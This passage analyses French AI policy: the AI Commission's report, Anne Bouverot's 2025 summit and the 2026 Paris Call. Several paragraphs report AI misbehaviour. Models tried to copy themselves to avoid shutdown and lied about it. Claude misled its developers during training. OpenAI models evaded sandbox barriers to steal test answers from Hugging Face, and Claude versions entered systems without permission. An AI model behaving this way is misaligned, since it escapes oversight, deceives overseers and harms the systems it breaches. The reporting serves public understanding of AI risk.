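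The mistake made the warning look more marginal and eccentric than it was. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Commission member Yann LeCun. Signing it did not require supporting a pause, but a reader who followed the footnote would have found a demand for one, which is much easier to reject.

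The Commission did consider safety, contrary to Pause IA's charge that it ignored the subject altogether. The members discussed red teaming, independent audits, technical standards and ways to make a model "forget" dangerous or private data. They wanted binding international standards, and wrote that companies could not be left to decide alone which values AI must respect. It would be fair to object that none of the 25 recommendations is specifically for research into keeping very capable systems under human control, although the members expected such systems to arrive.

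The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French organisation that works on AI risk, objects to the idea of a race. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* presents a poll that CeSIA commissioned from OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it for a time. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. The 42% is well below the 68% in the Commission's survey, but the polls offered different answers, so the gap doesn't show that people have become less worried. Neither poll measures how dangerous AI is, but they suggest that the public would have accepted a larger budget for testing it.

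The trade unions were divided over the report. In *Commission de l'IA* (2024), the CFDT, which had an official on the Commission, welcomed the proposals on training, consulting workers and evaluating algorithms. The CGT, a more combative confederation, criticised what it called the "Aghion report" in a statement to France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly. It feared that the Paris summit would lead to the World AI Organization that the Commission had proposed. It argued that governments could instead strengthen the International Labour Organization and have it set a standard for AI at work.

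That objection is stronger than it might seem. Workers' representatives have a quarter of the votes in the International Labour Organization, but trade unions would have had no group of their own in the new body. The Commission's summary mentions them as participants, but its design gave half the seats to states and split the rest among research, public-interest groups, companies and territories.

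### What the chairs and members argued

At the hearing on 26 March 2024, Bouverot described the Commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism". She said society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. When a senator asked about deepfakes, she pointed to watermarks that identify AI-generated video, punishment for fraudulent uses, and lessons in critical thinking starting in nursery school. She wanted independent public research to help regulators, and mentioned a new institute on AI and society at the École normale supérieure and Paris Dauphine University. She also regretted that the Commission had not covered AI's environmental impact more fully.

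Aghion spoke about risk as an economist. He said people feared that AI would destroy jobs and concentrate wealth, and he cited a study of French companies in which those that adopted AI created more jobs than they cut, though they lost some in administration and marketing. He defended open models because they let outsiders check and secure a system and make it easier for new companies to compete. As OPECST recorded it, nobody at the hearing raised existential risk, so the chairs did not have to defend their weakest chapter before parliament.

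Two members of the commission have argued the point in public. LeCun, then at Meta, called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. He holds that humans wish to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone does not produce that wish. He also thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and will not lead to human-level AI, and that engineers will make later systems safe step by step, as they did with jet engines.

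Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already answered the first of these points in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to dominate, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. So their disagreement is largely about whether engineers can specify those safeguards correctly, and whether they will do so before the machine is powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible.

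Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not through language models, so his view of those models is a claim about timing. His company, AMI Labs, is instead developing systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Language models have meanwhile become much better at reasoning and long tasks than he expected, which makes it riskier to rely on his timetable.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. But an AI system doesn't have to be godlike to help someone attack a power grid. Mensch has also argued that a model resembles a programming language, and that governments should regulate the products people build with it. In June 2025 he said the greater danger was that people would come to rely on AI and lose their skills.

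## What did Bouverot do as envoy for the 2025 summit?

Anne Bouverot was finishing the Commission's report when one of President Macron's aides phoned to offer her the post of special envoy for AI. Macron appointed her on 29 March 2024, sixteen days after she and Philippe Aghion had given him the report. The post was unpaid, and her main task was to prepare the international AI summit that France had volunteered to host. She and the Commission had recommended a very ambitious goal for this summit, the creation of a World AI Organization.

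### From "safety" to "action"

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 29 governments and a handful of companies discussed how people might misuse the most advanced models and how developers might lose control of them. Some companies agreed to let governments test models before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems.

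France dropped the word "safety" and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In July 2024 Bouverot said on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that safety had "a tendency to focus on the risks" and kept people from "being on the front foot". She also wanted no more voluntary commitments. When the host objected that nobody checks voluntary promises, Bouverot agreed and proposed setting standards and publishing how each company measured up to them.

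Tech Policy Press reported that the new name made people who work on AI safety uneasy because it suggested a turn towards growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks stressed at Bletchley to promote its own vision of AI governance.

The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, at the end of a week that also included scientific conferences and a cultural weekend. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. Safety, under the title "Trust in AI", was one of five themes. The others were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

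### What the Commission wanted from the summit

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them involving France. It thought they fell short of real governance because they produced only analysis, declarations and advice. It wanted a treaty to create a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The organization would also review the state of the science, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, and choose priorities for projects that would benefit the whole world.

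States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. If researchers, public-interest bodies, companies and territories split the other half equally, companies would hold an eighth of all seats.

The Commission considered copying aviation, where airlines agree on industry standards in a private association, IATA, and governments make the rules in a UN agency, ICAO. It decided against this because IATA has hundreds of member airlines, while an equivalent body for AI would be controlled by a few very large companies. It instead proposed putting companies and governments in the same organization and leaving technical standards to a largely independent unit. The funding plan fits poorly with this worry about company power, because the non-state members would pay half the costs and companies are the only ones among them with much money.

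The Commission proposed starting with a coalition of "like-minded countries" and hoped that France could be a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. A coalition could still have set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, as the European Union does, but the Commission did not discuss this option.

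The other two proposals were about sharing the benefits of AI. An international fund would spend about €500 million a year on free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in fields such as health and the environment. It would be separate from the World AI Organization, so that the same people would not both write the rules and hand out money. The Commission's plan budgeted €300 million over five years for all of France's AI diplomacy, enough to cover at most 12% of the fund's spending over that period.

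Under "1% AI", everyone investing heavily in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries. A company with 300,000 leading chips would offer 3,000, a tenth of what the Commission wanted for all of France.

### What the summit produced

| The Commission's request | Summit theme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Organization with binding standards | Global governance | Not created; 58 countries signed a non-binding statement |
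| Public-interest fund, €500 million a year | Public-interest AI | Current AI, a foundation launched with $400 million |
| "1% AI" for developing countries | Public-interest AI | Never adopted |
| Common methods for evaluating AI | Trust in AI | Work on existing commitments, no new ones for companies |
| Nothing on AI's environmental impact | No separate theme | Coalition for Sustainable AI |

The final statement committed its signatories to general principles, such as wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and international cooperation. China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, while the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

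Donald Trump's administration would not sign a list of principles, so it was never going to accept binding standards from a new organization. But the proposed World AI Organization seems to have stopped being a priority well before that administration took office. When the podcast host asked Bouverot in July 2024 for her top goal, she spoke of concrete results and public-interest AI, and she never mentioned the organization in the interview.

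The fund, a foundation called Current AI, fared better. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was one of the Commission's fifteen members and led the work on public-interest AI. A contact group of more than 200 people had met three times to prepare the foundation, which is meant to pay for things such as public datasets and open-source tools. Bouverot gave the example of AlphaFold, which could predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had spent decades adding their findings to a public database. She expected governments to provide half of the foundation's money, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each.

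Current AI's backers at the launch included France, Germany, India, Kenya and the American software company Salesforce. It started with $400 million, a little under €400 million, which was less than the Commission had wanted its proposed fund to spend in one year. Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which would come close to the Commission's figure.

Bouverot told parliament in March 2024 that she regretted how little the Commission had done on AI's environmental impact. As envoy, she made the issue her second priority. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France leads with two UN agencies, began with 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies. It is meant to agree on common measures of AI's environmental impact and to encourage more efficient hardware and software through rankings and perhaps prizes, but membership doesn't oblige a company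 to use less energy. Common measures would help because developers often don't disclose how long they trained a model and data centres don't publish how much energy their chips use.

### Bouverot on the danger of losing control

Bouverot recorded the podcast on 19 July 2024, the day a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Asked whether such failures put more pressure on her, she said chatbots were "not critical systems", because one that stops answering is annoying but doesn't delay a flight. She wanted sectors such as aviation to have specific procedures for AI, as they had for earlier innovations.

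Bouverot compared testing a model with testing a medicine, which trials can validate even if nobody fully understands how it works. The comparison is good, but it supports stricter rules than the standards and public rankings she was proposing, since a drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market.

Shortly before the 2025 summit, an interviewer asked Bouverot why its agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she replied. She thought there had been "a bit of a science fiction moment" around the time of the Bletchley summit, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and said the 2025 summit would work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

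There was some evidence by then. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that leading models in a fictional scenario had tried to copy themselves to another server when threatened with shutdown, and had sometimes lied about it afterwards. That month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research also showed that a version of Anthropic's model Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. The experiments showed some of the behaviour that would make an AI dangerous if it could get out of human control, but they did not establish that it could, because they were artificial and the attempts to escape failed.

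In her opening address at the summit, Bouverot called AI's "current trajectory" environmentally unsustainable. In an article published on 14 February, three days after the summit closed, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, alongside concentrated power, jobs and the environment. It isn't clear whether she meant operators losing control of machines or societies losing their say over technology. The French Foreign Ministry was more direct in a memo, calling for an ambitious international response on safety that included anticipating "the most extreme risks".

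### The complaint that safety was sidelined

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, suspected that France was giving safety less priority to show companies it would not regulate them heavily. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, thought the summit looked like a French industry fair. It included a business event at Station F, a large start-up hub in Paris, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment pledges.

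Yoshua Bengio was the most serious critic because he had led the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD backed. It appeared on 29 January 2025, and the organisers put it on the summit programme under "Trust in AI". Bengio supported spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, but he argued that losing control of AI would be so serious that governments should take precautions before scientists agree on how likely it is. Bouverot preferred to work from consensus, which would mean waiting for that agreement.

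The organisers replied that they were broadening the discussion. Some researchers who study harms such as bias and disinformation supported them. Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who had attended Bletchley, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, said talk of such risks gave policymakers little they could act on.

Both groups had a case, and a summit with five themes could have served both. The lack of follow-up is harder to defend. Bouverot said that companies had already made plenty of commitments and that the summit would take stock of them. In Seoul, the companies had promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks by the Paris meeting. The organisers could have published a list of which companies had done so, without asking for new promises, but the final statement only took note of the earlier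 commitments.

### Delhi and Bouverot's later work

India held the next summit in Delhi in February 2026 and continued in the same direction as the Paris summit. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the global agenda moved from safety towards AI adoption and economic development. The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris.

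Bouverot promoted the Delhi meeting in The Tribune's *2026 will be year of French-Indian innovation* (2025). Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026) summarises her keynote of 20 February, in which she welcomed the choice of India as a sign that AI did not belong to a few nations or corporations. She had made the same case for public-interest AI two years earlier. She also sat on a panel at a side event where Bengio was among the opening speakers, according to the United Nations' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* programme.

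In France, she co-chairs the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, an advisory council, with Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the state's cybersecurity agency. According to the Tokyo Forum's speaker profile, *Anne Bouverot*, she was still Macron's envoy in late 2026 and "now advises companies". The profile doesn't name the companies, though their names would be useful to know after the dispute over Cédric O.

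### The Paris Call of November 2026

By autumn 2026 French ministers were speaking about AI very differently. Jean-Noël Barrot, who had defended the government in the Senate as digital minister in 2023, was now foreign minister. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he explained why France had asked the UN Security Council to meet on AI on 23 September. In July, OpenAI models had got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise. Versions of Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that models that could act outside their designers' limits were "a very real threat". Three weeks after the meeting, Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI (Loupia, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au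 rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, 2026).

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. He convened them under the name "Global Tech Thinkers", according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and "loss of control". Developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

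The lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

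The Paris Call doesn't mention Bouverot. As envoy she may well have worked on it, but there is no evidence that she did. It is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, centred on the risks of advanced models, and in 2024 she had argued for moving beyond that kind of agreement. The signatories credited the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork but did not mention France's own 2025 summit.

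France's position on the dangers of AI has changed. The 2025 agenda left out loss of control, but in 2026 Macron signed a text that treats it as a risk to manage. The position on open models also shifted slightly. The Commission had seen no significant additional risk in them. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, but insisted on the benefits of open development.

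France's willingness to impose requirements has changed much less. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. The call contains no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. In 2024 the Commission wanted an international organization with binding powers. The signatories of 2026 agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting serious incidents.
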